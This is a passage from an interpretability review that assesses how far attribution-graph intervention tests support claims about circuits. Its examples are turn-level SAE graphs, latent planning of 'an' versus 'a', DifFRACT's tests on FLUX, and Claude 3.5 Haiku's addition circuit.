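*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds graphs that trace influence between turns of a conversation. In 36,000 interventions on 300 conversations, it moved the activations along a source feature's decoder direction and measured the change in a target feature's pre-activation. The sign of the change matched the graph for nearly 100% of connections on average and for at least 95% in every graph. This shows that the connections are accurate as estimates of direct influence, but it is weaker evidence about effects further downstream, because direct connections probably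 account for much of the agreement.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tests the indirect effects more directly. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest Qwen 3 model tested seems to plan the word "accountant" and so chooses "an" over "a". Ablating the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activations by five in models that had failed at the task made it more likely. With all other features frozen, leaving only direct effects, ablation did less harm and amplification hurt about as often as it helped. The planning features must therefore work largely through other features, but the experiment doesn't show which ones matter because it froze them all at once.

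### A test in an image model

*DifFRACT* tested such predictions independently on FLUX.1[schnell], using 86 attribution graphs and the 30 most influential features in each. It ablated each feature separately in the original generator and measured the effect on the other 29, which gave 870 ordered pairs per graph. Ablating them in the corrected model would have been circular, because the graph describes that model.

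The average Spearman correlation was 0.68 for graphs that explain image features and 0.55 for graphs that explain prompt features. *DifFRACT* describes the first figure as comparable to Anthropic's 0.72, but the tests differ. FLUX's attention and normalization could respond to the ablation, which should make the ablation's effects harder to predict. Choosing only the most influential features may also lower a rank correlation, because it leaves out many pairs that are easy to rank as weak. The 86 graphs came from the paper's case studies, so they aren't a random sample.

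The graphs were better at identifying the strongest effects than at ranking the rest. When predicted influence was low or moderate, pairs with similar predictions could have real effects that differed by a factor of ten or more.

Graphs with smaller error terms did not give better rankings. In the text graphs, features supplied about 84% of the target's explained input and error nodes about 4%. In the image graphs, the shares were 46% and 30%, but the rank correlation was higher. The difference may come from the weaker connections within the text graphs, since the Pearson correlation, which depends mostly on strong effects, was similar for both. Still, this result is a reason not to treat a low share of error as evidence that a graph will predict interventions well.

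### Which claims about a circuit the tests support

As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues, comparing outputs cannot distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same output in every test. Perturbations can tell some of these mechanisms apart.

The best-supported claims describe the intervention itself, such as "suppressing these features makes this answer less likely". They hold for the original model even if the transcoder is a poor copy of the MLP, because the experiment was run on the original model. However, Ameisen and colleagues typically changed several related features at once and reported the intervention layer with the largest effect. They also often had to push features well beyond their normal range. In the acronym example, reversing the sign of one group's activation had little effect on the answer until the reversed activation was made five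 times as strong. Such results show that the features can influence the answer, but not how much they normally contribute.

Showing that one feature acts through another requires a test that blocks the intermediate step. It isn't enough to confirm the direct connection or to show that both features affect the answer.

Precise numerical predictions have the least support. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, so the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph was right about the two paths but wasn't enough to predict the exact result. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their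 predictions are reasonably good a few layers after a perturbation and much worse many layers after it. Their tests also can't detect effects on attention patterns.
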